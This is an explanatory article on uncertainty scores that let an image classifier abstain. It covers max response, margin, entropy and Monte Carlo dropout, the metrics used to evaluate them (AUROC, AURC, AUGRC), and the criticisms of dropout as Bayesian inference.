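# Uncertainty scores for deciding when an image classifier should abstain: max response, margin, entropy, Monte Carlo dropout and feature distances

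## Classifiers that abstain, and how abstention is measured

Selective classification lets a trained classifier decline to answer when its prediction looks unreliable. Each prediction gets an uncertainty score, which is higher the less reliable the prediction seems. If the score exceeds a cut-off, the system abstains and hands the image to a person or a slower model. Otherwise, it releases the label. The idea dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow wrote about character recognition with a reject option. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes a recent medical use, in which the classifier's most confident readings of cervical smears are accepted and the rest are referred.

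Researchers have proposed many uncertainty scores. Scores based on the network's output, or on the distance between a new image and the training images inside the network, need little computation. Monte Carlo dropout needs more because it runs the network many times with parts of it switched off. Comparing these scores requires agreement on what a score should detect and how to measure its success, and neither is fully settled.

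### From image to decision

An image classifier is a long chain of arithmetic with class probabilities at the end. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a typical small one, a ResNet-18 with about eleven million adjustable weights, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes (cats, trucks, airplanes and so on). Most of the network serves to turn the pixels into 512 numbers, the features. Individual features have no names, but training arranges them so that images of one class tend to end up near one another. The final layer then forms ten weighted sums of the features, one for each class. These sums are the logits, and they can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

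p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_10))

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. With three classes and logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and −1 for truck, the exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, and the probabilities are about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The predicted label is "cat". The probabilities cover only the known classes, with no entry for "none of these", so a photograph of a teapot still gets probabilities for cat, dog and truck that add up to one.

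A classifier that can abstain computes a score s from the network's features, logits or probabilities and releases the label only if s ≤ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. Such scores are post-hoc, meaning that they need no retraining. The threshold is usually chosen using labelled images kept apart from the training data. Gogulapati used 1,000 of them and picked the most permissive threshold at which a statistical upper bound on the error rate stayed under 5%. With entropy as the score (a measure of how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes), the rule released 84.82% of the labels on fresh test images, and 2.05% of those were wrong. Without abstention, the same network got 7.08% wrong.

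### Three kinds of trouble

A network can give a wrong label for different reasons. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with an imaginary classifier for apes and bears. An error on a familiar class occurs when the classifier mislabels an ordinary photograph of an ape from the same source as the training data, perhaps because the picture shows too little of the animal. Under what is usually called covariate shift, the picture still shows an ape, but it is blurred or noisy, was taken with a different camera, or shows a breed absent from training. A correct label exists, and the network may well produce it. If the picture shows a meerkat or a house number, no available label is right. The meerkat belongs to a near novel class, since it is at least an animal in a similar setting, and the house number belongs to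 a far one.

It is not obvious what uncertainty score an altered image should get. A blurred ape that the network still labels "ape" should score high if the goal is to detect unusual inputs, but low if the goal is to prevent wrong answers. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to catch a classifier's failures, the test should sort images into "wrong" and "correct" rather than "outlier" and "inlier", since how much alteration makes an outlier is largely a matter of opinion. This seems right for abstention. The choice hardly matters for images of a novel class, because every label the network can give them is wrong.

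A score may do well on one of these problems and badly on another, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Scores built on softmax probabilities measure how clearly one known label beats the rest. An image halfway between cat and dog splits the probability and gets a high uncertainty score, which is useful, although nothing about the image is new. But if a cat-dog classifier is given an airplane that happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs, it puts most of the probability on one label and the uncertainty score stays low.

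Feature-space distances measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images, so they could in principle flag the airplane. But training favors only features that help separate the known classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and tested it on dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the features in each direction, separated dogs from images of the known classes barely better than chance.

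Softmax scores discard much of the information in a network's features. Max response, for example, is a single number, the largest softmax probability. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) point out that for a network with 768 features, at any given input, small movements in 767 of the 768 possible directions leave max response unchanged to first order. A feature distance can detect some of that movement, but whether the movement is related to errors is an empirical question.

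### Coverage, selective risk and AUROC

Coverage is the share of inputs for which the system releases a label. Selective risk is the error rate among the released labels. The table below lists ten invented predictions, ordered from most to least reliable by an uncertainty score. Each row gives the coverage and selective risk when the threshold equals that row's score, so the system releases the labels in that row and every row above it.

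| Place | Uncertainty score | Prediction | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | correct | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | correct | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.04 | correct | 0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.09 | correct | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.15 | correct | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| 7 | 0.22 | correct | 0.7 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| 8 | 0.31 | wrong | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.250 |
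| 9 | 0.45 | correct | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.58 | wrong | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.300 |

A threshold of 0.25, for example, releases seven labels, one of them wrong, so coverage is 0.7 and selective risk is 0.143. Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve, which is usually much smoother with thousands of images. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, plot it for a network on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes. The error rate is about 0.29 when the network labels every image and about 0.06 when it labels only the half it is most confident about.

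AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the fraction of pairs, each made of one wrong and one correct prediction, in which the wrong prediction has the higher uncertainty score. If ten predictions are ranked from least to most uncertain and the three wrong ones are in places 4, 8 and 10, they form 21 pairs with the seven correct ones. The three errors score higher than three, six and seven correct predictions respectively, which is 16 of the 21 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.762. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC is a rescaled form of rank correlation. The same calculation works with "novel class" and "familiar class" in place of "wrong" and "correct". Papers call both results AUROC, so readers need to check which one is reported.

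### One number for the whole curve

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is in its simplest discrete form the average of the last column. Here the ten selective risks add up to 1.532, so AURC is 0.153. Lower is better, but even a perfect score could not reach zero, because full coverage includes the three wrong labels. A perfect score would put them in places 8, 9 and 10. The selective risks would then be zero through place 7, followed by 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, for an average of 0.065. e-AURC is the excess over this minimum, 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088.

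For large test sets, Geifman and colleagues approximate the minimum by r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), where r is the overall error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is poor on ten predictions, where it gives 0.050, but it was off by only 0.00002 on their 10,000 CIFAR-100 images.

Subtracting the minimum possible AURC was meant to make results comparable across problems, but it only partly does. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, imagine two classifiers, one 20% accurate and the other 80%, that each give all their predictions the same score. Such scores can't rank predictions, so AUROC is 0.5 for both classifiers, but e-AURC is about 0.32 for the weaker one and 0.18 for the stronger.

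This does no harm when all the scores being compared come from one frozen network. The errors and the unavoidable part of AURC are then the same for every score, so AURC and e-AURC put the scores in the same order. Monte Carlo dropout, however, averages many passes, which can change the predicted labels and therefore the errors. Jaeger and colleagues warn that AUROC can then be higher for a method that damages the classifier by adding easily spotted errors. This was one of their reasons for recommending AURC, which reflects accuracy as well as ranking.

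A single number such as AURC can still mislead a user with a fixed requirement. Galil and colleagues compare two classifiers on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no threshold raises its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below one half, so it is the better choice for a user who can tolerate at most 5% errors.

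### The flaw in AURC, and AUGRC

Two years after that recommendation, several of the same researchers found a deeper problem, which is that AURC gives the most weight to errors in the most confident predictions. An error counts towards selective risk in its own row and every row below, and the early rows have small denominators. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that an error in place t among N predictions adds (1/N)(1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N) to AURC. With ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.010. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) likewise shows that AURC amounts to a reweighted error rate.

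Suppose the error in place 4 of the table moves up to place 3, and the error in place 8 moves down to place 9. One badly ordered pair appears and another disappears, so AUROC stays at 0.762, but AURC rises from 0.153 to 0.174.

Traub and colleagues built rankings of 20 predictions in which AURC improves although accuracy and AUROC both get worse. They also found this on CIFAR-10, where an entropy score from Monte Carlo dropout had a better AURC than another method with higher accuracy and better ranking. The cause was a few high-confidence errors among that method's 446. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so the other method's worse AURC partly reflected labelling mistakes.

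Their replacement is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, and the change lies in the denominator. Selective risk divides the number of released errors by the number of released labels. Generalized risk divides it by the number of all inputs, released or not, which makes it the chance that an arbitrary input ends in an undetected error. AUGRC is the area under this quantity plotted against coverage. Moving an error by one place now changes the result by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, with acc for accuracy, Traub and colleagues derive

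AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ (1 − acc)²

The last term is the value of AUGRC under a perfect ranking, and the term before it is the amount added by badly ordered pairs. AUGRC lies between 0 and ½, and better accuracy or better ranking always lowers it. If accuracy is fixed, as with post-hoc scores on one network, AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC.

Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 scores on five of the six datasets that Traub and colleagues examined. Researchers have not settled on one measure since. Shin and Kim, for example, use e-AURC as their main measure, AUGRC as a second and AUROC as a check. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to test sets that mix familiar and novel images, and to systems with two scores, each with its own threshold. The extended measure never gives a worse value than ordinary AURC because it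 assumes the most favourable combinations of thresholds, so it is best read as an optimistic bound.

### Only the order counts

The calculations above used the scores only to sort the rows. Multiplying the scores by a thousand, taking their square roots or replacing them with the ranks 1 to 10 would leave the same labels released at every coverage. This is why a max response between 0 and 1 can be compared directly with a feature distance that runs into the hundreds. Once both are oriented so that higher means less reliable, the comparison consists of sorting the images by each score, releasing the same share under both, and counting the errors. Only the threshold has to be in the score's own units. A common scale is useful for merging two scores into one, and Shin and Kim get it by converting each value to its percentile among correctly classified validation images.

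When two images have the same score, software that ranks them in an arbitrary order adds noise to the result. Gogulapati and *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) both average over all possible orders within a tie. Ties can be common. Jaeger and colleagues tested a very accurate network on CIFAR-10 and found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the largest probabilities to exactly 1. The AUROC of max response was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers.

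### Ranking is not calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions with a probability of 0.8 turn out correct. Galil and colleagues show how much calibration can differ from ranking, using two imaginary models that forecast whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same.

Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every forecast a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated but no help for abstention, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong forecasts. Its AUROC is 0.5, and every investment carries the same 5% risk. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, because forecasts at 0.6 always come true and forecasts at 0.4 never do. However, its AUROC is 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 removes every error, so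 an investor who can abstain can follow model B on 40% of shares without any risk.

Model A still has the better AURC, at 0.05 against roughly 0.23 for model B by the formula given earlier. (Galil and colleagues print 0.12 for model B, apparently by mistake, but A is better on that figure too.) This ranking makes some sense, since an investor who had to bet on every share would do far better with A.

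Abstention therefore requires scores that rank cases well, but they need not be meaningful probabilities. As Jaeger and colleagues note, someone who wants to pass on the most doubtful 20% of cases, or to keep errors under 5%, can set the cut-off using labelled validation data. Recalibration does not reliably repair a score that ranks cases badly. A correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, and Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

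Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method, divides all the logits by one constant before the softmax. The predicted label stays the same, but the effect on the largest probability depends on the other logits, so two images can swap order when ranked by that probability. Across 523 ImageNet classifiers, Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC as well.

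## Scores computed from the network's output: max response, margin, entropy and Monte Carlo dropout

The simplest uncertainty scores are calculated from the softmax probabilities. Max response uses the largest probability, margin uses the two largest, and entropy uses all of them. These three scores need only one pass through the network and no access to the training data. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) computes its score from many passes of the same image.

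### Max response, margin and entropy

Write p₁ for the largest softmax probability and p₂ for the second largest. Max response is p₁ itself, and subtracting it from one turns it into an uncertainty score:

s = 1 − p₁

For the photograph with probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.27 for dog and 0.01 for truck, the score is 0.28. If the probabilities were accurate, this would be the chance that the label "cat" is wrong, which is the main theoretical argument for the score.

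Max response is older than deep learning. Ji, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks*, trace it to Chow's 1957 work and to a 1995 paper in which Cordella and colleagues tried to make multilayer perceptrons, an early type of neural network, more reliable as classifiers. Two 2017 papers revived it for modern networks. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed it as a baseline for detecting both misclassified images and images from outside the training distribution, and Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv used it for selective classification. Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2023), in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know*, still call it the traditional baseline. It is also called softmax response or maximum softmax probability (MSP).

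Margin is the gap between the two largest probabilities. A small gap means a close contest, so the uncertainty score is

s = 1 − (p₁ − p₂)

In the cat example, the margin is 0.45 and the score is 0.55. Ji and colleagues credit margin to Scheffer, Decomain and Wrobel, who published it in a 2001 paper on extracting information from text with hidden Markov models, which are statistical models for sequences.

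Entropy, the measure of how evenly the probabilities spread, comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication of 1948. For K classes it is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p_K ln p_K)

A class with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The cat photograph has an entropy of 0.64 nats, against a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Higher entropy already means a less reliable prediction, so the score needs no change of sign.

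Max response, margin and entropy add negligible computation. Even entropy takes only one logarithm per class, while the forward pass that produces the probabilities takes millions or billions of multiplications.

### Where the three disagree

Suppose a classifier with six classes gives these probabilities for two images:

| Image | Probabilities | Max response | Margin | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
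| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.50, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.50 |

Images A and B have the same max response. A is much less reliable by margin, because its second class is only 0.01 behind the first, while B is less reliable by entropy, because half its probability is spread over five classes. If the probabilities are accurate, each label has a 50% chance of being wrong, so a user who only wants to avoid wrong labels has no reason to withhold one before the other. A user with other aims might, because a person who receives image A has two likely classes to choose between, while a person who receives image B has six.

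These images are close to the largest disagreement between scores that is possible with six classes. When the largest probability is 0.50, the margin can be anywhere from 0 to 0.40 and the entropy from 0.69 to 1.50, but when it is 0.99, the margin must lie between 0.980 and 0.988 and the entropy between 0.056 and 0.072. A largest probability this high nearly determines the other two scores, so any large differences between the rankings must come from images on which the network is less confident.

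An entropy ranking can differ more from a max response or margin ranking as the number of classes grows. Suppose a classifier with 100 classes gives one image 0.90 for its top class and spreads the remaining 0.10 evenly over the other 99. It gives another image 0.70 for its top class and 0.30 for a single rival. The first prediction has an entropy of 0.78 nats and the second 0.61, so entropy ranks the first as less reliable, while max response and margin both rank it as more reliable. Small probabilities on many irrelevant classes can therefore affect an entropy ranking in a way they cannot affect the other two.

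With two classes, max response, margin and entropy all rank images in the same order, so they release the same labels at every coverage. The probabilities are p₁ and 1 − p₁, so the margin is 2p₁ − 1, which rises steadily with p₁. Entropy falls steadily as p₁ goes from 0.5 to 1, and is 0.67 nats at 0.6 and 0.33 at 0.9. Any differences between the three scores' results on a two-class task are therefore due to rounding.

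They also share a limitation that comes from the softmax function. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so logits of 3, 2 and −1 give the same probabilities as logits of 13, 12 and 9. If the general level of the logits differs between familiar and unfamiliar images, none of the three scores can reflect that difference. The logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits, has the same limitation because it equals ln(p₁/p₂). But it orders images differently from the ordinary margin, because it depends on the ratio of the two probabilities and ignores how much probability the other classes have.

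### What a single pass leaves out

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, motivate MC dropout by arguing that people often mistake softmax probabilities for the model's confidence. A network's weights are one fit to a limited set of training images, and other weights might have fitted those images about as well while giving very different logits for a new one. The softmax function uses only the fitted network's logits, so its probabilities don't account for this variation. For an image far from the training data, the probability can be near 1 even though nothing in the data justifies it.

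Suppose, for example, that four equally plausible sets of weights give a two-class image logit gaps of 14, 8, 2 and −4 in favour of "cat". The average gap is 5, which the softmax converts to a probability of 0.993 for "cat". Applying the softmax to each gap before averaging gives probabilities of about 1.000, 1.000, 0.881 and 0.018, which average 0.725. Both methods predict "cat", but only the second probability reflects the disagreement among the sets of weights.

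Deep ensembles supply such alternatives by training many networks separately, but this multiplies the computation needed for training. MC dropout gets them from one network.

### Dropout in training and in use

Dropout was introduced to reduce overfitting. Each time an image passes through the network during training, every unit in the chosen layers has some chance of having its output set to zero. This probability is the dropout rate, commonly between 0.1 and 0.5. The weight update then uses the same pattern of active units, called the mask. Because any unit may be missing on the next pass, the network cannot rely too heavily on particular combinations of units.

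In ordinary use dropout is turned off. The software scales the weights to make up for the larger number of active units, and a single pass gives the prediction. MC dropout leaves it on:

1. Train a network with dropout in one or more layers.
2. Run the new image through it T times, with a fresh random mask each time, and keep the T lists of softmax probabilities.
3. Average the lists. The class with the highest average is the predicted label.
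4. Compute an uncertainty score from the average, or from the differences between the lists, and abstain if it exceeds the threshold.

Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder Attractors for Uncertainty Estimation*, used Monte Carlo dropout on images in a typical way. They ran 20 passes with a dropout rate of 0.33, averaged the softmax outputs, and rejected an image if the entropy of the average was too high. They divided the entropy by ln K to scale it from 0 to 1, which changes the threshold but not how the images rank.

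Gal and Ghahramani illustrated Monte Carlo dropout with a handwritten 1 that they rotated in steps. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on the MNIST handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last fully connected layer. They ran each of the twelve rotated images through the network 100 times. The predicted label was 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. When the digit was upright, the logits for 1 stayed well clear of those for the other classes in every pass. In the middle of the rotation the ranges overlapped, and the softmax output for a single class could fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They suggest that a person should label such an image. The example covers only one digit and includes no error rates.

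The computation required for the passes depends on where dropout is applied. If it acts throughout the network, twenty passes take about twenty times the computation of one, although suitable hardware can run them in parallel. If it acts only before the final layer, as in LeNet, the software can compute everything up to that point once and repeat only the last step. However, the masks then act on a fixed set of features, so two images with the same features get the same distribution of outputs. When the features of dog images fall among those of cat images, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, dropout after the features cannot distinguish them.

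MC dropout is a post-hoc method only for networks that already contain dropout. Many image classifiers do not, so their users must add it and train again. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) describes adding dropout layers after each normalization step of an existing convolutional network and then training as usual. Rabanser and colleagues point to a benefit of post-hoc methods in privacy-protected training. Max response and MC dropout only process the outputs of a finished model, so they reveal nothing more about the training data, while each additional network in an ensemble uses up part of the privacy budget.

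The result also varies from run to run because the masks are random. In the worst case, where half the passes give a class probability 1 and the other half give it 0, the average of 20 passes has a standard error of 0.11, and the average of 100 passes has a standard error of 0.05. Images with similar scores can therefore change order when the calculation is repeated. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found ten enough for a reasonable estimate of the average.

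### The argument that the passes sample a posterior

Researchers were already averaging over randomly thinned networks before 2015, when Gal and Ghahramani gave a reason to treat the variation between passes as a measure of the network's uncertainty.

In Bayesian statistics, one starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible weights, and updates it with the training data D. The result is the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. The prediction for a new image x averages over all of them:

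p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

With millions of weights, nobody can compute this integral. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) from which sampling is easy, and adjusts q to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. The usual yardstick of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Minimizing it amounts to minimizing

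−E_q[ln p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ prior)

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The left-hand term rewards a good fit to the data, and the right-hand term penalizes straying from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a q whose samples are made by setting randomly chosen columns of each layer's weight matrix M to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the units that feed those columns. Only M is adjustable. The left-hand term can then be estimated by drawing one random mask for each training image and computing the loss, as training with dropout already does. The right-hand term is approximately a constant times the sum of the squared weights, which is weight decay, a standard penalty that most training already includes. On this argument, training a network with dropout and weight decay fits q to a posterior. Running the network with a random mask draws a sample from q, and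 averaging T passes approximates the integral. The full claim is that the network approximates a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions.

The derivation also dictates how strong the weight decay λ should be:

λ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nτ)

Here r is the dropout rate, N the number of training examples, l a length-scale that expresses how smooth the user expects the function to be, and τ the precision of the observations, which is 1 for classification. Weight decay should therefore shrink as the training set grows. In practice most people tune it for accuracy along with the other settings, without considering what prior it implies.

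### From many passes to one score

The T lists of probabilities can be summarized in several ways. Applying max response or entropy to the average list gives a score of the same type as before, and the entropy of the average has the name predictive entropy. Other summaries measure disagreement. One is the variance of a class's probability across the passes. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which concerns classifiers that separate real astronomical events from false detections, uses the mean as the prediction and this variance as the uncertainty. Another is mutual information:

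I = H(average of the passes) − average of H(each pass)

If every pass gives the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and I is zero. It grows when individual passes are confident but predict different classes. The table compares three images in a task with two classes, cat and dog.

| Probability of "cat" in each pass | Mean | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information | Variance |
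|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| half the passes 1, half 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The first two images have the same predictive entropy, but their mutual information is at opposite ends of its range. The usual interpretation is that the first image is ambiguous in itself, perhaps a blurred animal that could be either class, and every version of the network agrees on that. More training data would not help, so the uncertainty is called aleatoric. In the second image the versions of the network disagree, and more data might settle the matter, so the uncertainty is called epistemic. Most images, like the third, have some of both.

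Variance can be split in the same way when there are two classes. If p is the probability of one class in a single pass and p̄ is its mean over all passes, then p̄(1 − p̄) equals the variance of p between passes plus the average of p(1 − p), the variance within each pass. For the first image, all of the 0.25 is variance within passes, and for the second, all of it is variance between passes.

Predictive entropy is the safer score for a classifier that should avoid wrong labels. The first two images are equally bad for such a classifier, since the averaged network gives each label a 50% chance, but a system that ranked images by mutual information alone would release the label of the first before almost any other. Mutual information suits the search for images that the network has not learned about. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), a review, describes astronomers who classified the shapes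 of galaxies with 30 dropout passes and chose the galaxies with the highest mutual information for people to label next, a strategy called Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Mutual information may not also reveal images of novel classes, because the dropout passes may not disagree on them.

### Spread and the amount of data

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but Ian Osband argued in a 2016 workshop paper that the spread produced by dropout need not. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) stated this as a lemma. Training minimizes the average loss plus a penalty on the weights. Copying every training example a thousand times leaves the average loss unchanged for any given weights, so the best weights are unchanged too. The dropout rate also stays the same, so the network shows exactly the same spread as before,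 whereas a Bayesian posterior would become much narrower after a thousand times as many observations.

The lemma holds the penalty fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's formula reduces the penalty as N grows, so the lemma describes common practice better than their theory. But the difficulty remains even when the penalty shrinks with N. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, works out dropout for linear regression, where the exact posterior is known. Its formulas can be applied to a model with a single weight whose true value is 2, with noise, prior and inputs all of variance 1 and a dropout rate of 0.5. The exact posterior variance of the weight is 1/(N + 1), or 0.09 after ten observations and 0.001 after a thousand. Under dropout, the weight is either zero or its fitted value, and its variance is a quarter of the square of that value, or about 0.83 after ten observations and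 1.00 after a thousand. The dropout variance grows slightly because the penalty weakens and the fitted weight moves closer to 2.

Gal replied that the dropout rate should itself be fitted. In the linear model, the best rate falls to zero as data accumulates, and the spread falls to zero with it. He found a similar tendency in networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on noisy points along a straight line. With ten points, the fitted rates were close to 0.5 in every layer except the first. With 10,000 points, the rates in those layers had fallen to between 0.1 and 0.2, and the epistemic part of the uncertainty had fallen too. The rates fall because the term in the objective that favours a rate of 0.5 weakens with more data. It is proportional to the size of the layer and inversely proportional to the number of training examples.

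The dropout rate is hard to fit with standard training methods because they need smooth changes, and a mask of zeros and ones does not change smoothly. *Concrete Dropout* instead draws values that are nearly always close to 0 or 1 but can lie in between, which allows training to adjust the rate together with the weights. Osband and colleagues accept that this improves the approximation, but add that there is no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it ends up from exact Bayesian inference. Gal also reports mixed results from fitting the rate. In one set of experiments, a rate of 0.5 scored better on the variational objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout gave a better likelihood on test data.

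Most users have not adopted the repair. *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that the dropout rate is usually an arbitrary value, often 0.5, or the result of a grid search. The 2026 work on astronomical spectra tried a grid of values, found the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, and used 12.5%. A rate chosen for accuracy has no particular connection to how uncertain the network should be.

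Gal and Ghahramani, however, fitted networks with tanh units to measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and found that dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 gave visibly different spreads early in training but almost indistinguishable ones at the end, apparently because the weights had adapted to the rate. *Deep Insights* still gives as a general rule that lower rates mean less predictive uncertainty for a model of fixed size, so the observation seems specific to that experiment.

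### Whether the method is Bayesian

A more basic objection concerns the shape of q. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout is "essentially non-Bayesian". For example, if a model has two weights with fitted values 3 and 1, and dropout removes each with probability 0.2, the only weights that can be drawn are (3, 1), (3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), with probabilities 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. A true posterior would normally spread smoothly around the best-fitting values, but dropout puts all the probability on these four points, three of which are included only because dropout sets weights to zero.

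Le Folgoc and colleagues tested this on a regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior has a formula. Dropout produced 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions, none of them the true one, so the approximation gave the truth a probability of zero. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.19 for a simple alternative that fits an independent Gaussian to each weight and 0.84 for the most flexible Gaussian they tried. Gal and Ghahramani had mentioned the many peaks of the dropout distribution as a property of their approximation. Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that these peaks appear even when the true posterior has only one, so they carry no information about the data.

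The zero probability is less serious than the position of the spikes. Any finite collection of networks, including an ensemble of separately trained ones, misses the exact truth, and its average prediction may still be good. The position of the spikes matters more because the fitted weights and the dropout rate completely determine the spread. No separate quantity can make it wide for poorly determined weights and narrow for well determined ones.

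Gal concedes part of the technical point in *Deep Insights*. With an ordinary Gaussian prior, the bound behind the derivation diverges when the components of q are exact spikes, so the original argument treats them as very narrow Gaussians. He shows that restricting the prior to a fine grid of values keeps the bound finite, so the derivation holds without changing the training gradients or moving the spikes.

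Dropout can also be interpreted as Bayesian inference about a different model. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe one in which every weight has its own on-off switch and many switches are off under the prior. MC dropout then samples the switches from the prior without updating them on data, and fits a single best estimate of the weights. *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* (2018) also interprets dropout as a kind of prior that pulls weights towards zero. On these readings, the dropout rate is an assumption the user makes. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) notes that in the original derivation, too, the user chooses the rate and fitting does not change it. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) keeps the dropout masks but replaces the KL divergence with a broader family of measures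 of closeness, and reports better uncertainty estimates and accuracy.

### A spread that stays flat

The most recent criticism comes from experiments in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) trained small networks to predict a number from a single input, with a gap in the middle of the training data. They compared the spread of predictions inside the gap with the spread where there was data. For a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with a method that needs much more computation, uncertainty rose in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. MC dropout, at a rate of 0.15, gave nearly the same spread everywhere, whether there were 15, 50 or 150 training points. With two inputs and 10,000 training points, its spread again did not increase in the region without data, although the network made large errors there.

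Combining several dropout networks trained from different random starting weights gave more sensible uncertainty estimates, since the networks differed most where data was scarce. But this is an ensemble, and MC dropout was supposed to avoid the need to train several networks. Djupskås and colleagues do not reject MC dropout, but ask for more experiments.

Gal and Ghahramani had found a different result on the carbon dioxide data. Their network with ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, became more uncertain as it extrapolated further from the measurements. With tanh units, whose output levels off, the spread stayed bounded. The two sets of results may be compatible. Far outside the data, the outputs of a ReLU network tend to grow in proportion to the input, and so do the differences between outputs under different dropout masks. In a gap between two groups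 of training points, the outputs stay moderate and nothing forces them to differ much from mask to mask. This failure to signal uncertainty in the gap is provable for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, but deeper networks can in principle avoid it. If this explanation is right, part of the spread reflects the size of the input and has little to do with missing data.

### What matters for a ranking

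A system that abstains needs only the order of the scores, and several of these objections are not about the order. A score can rank wrong predictions above correct ones even if the KL divergence is infinite. It can also do so if the spread is too wide for every image, and the threshold can account for the excess because it is set using labelled validation data. The lemma about copied data compares two training sets, whereas a ranking compares images under one trained network. The lemma also leaves open whether the spread can be smaller for well-represented classes than for rare ones, because copying only the cat images would change the balance of the average loss and therefore the weights.

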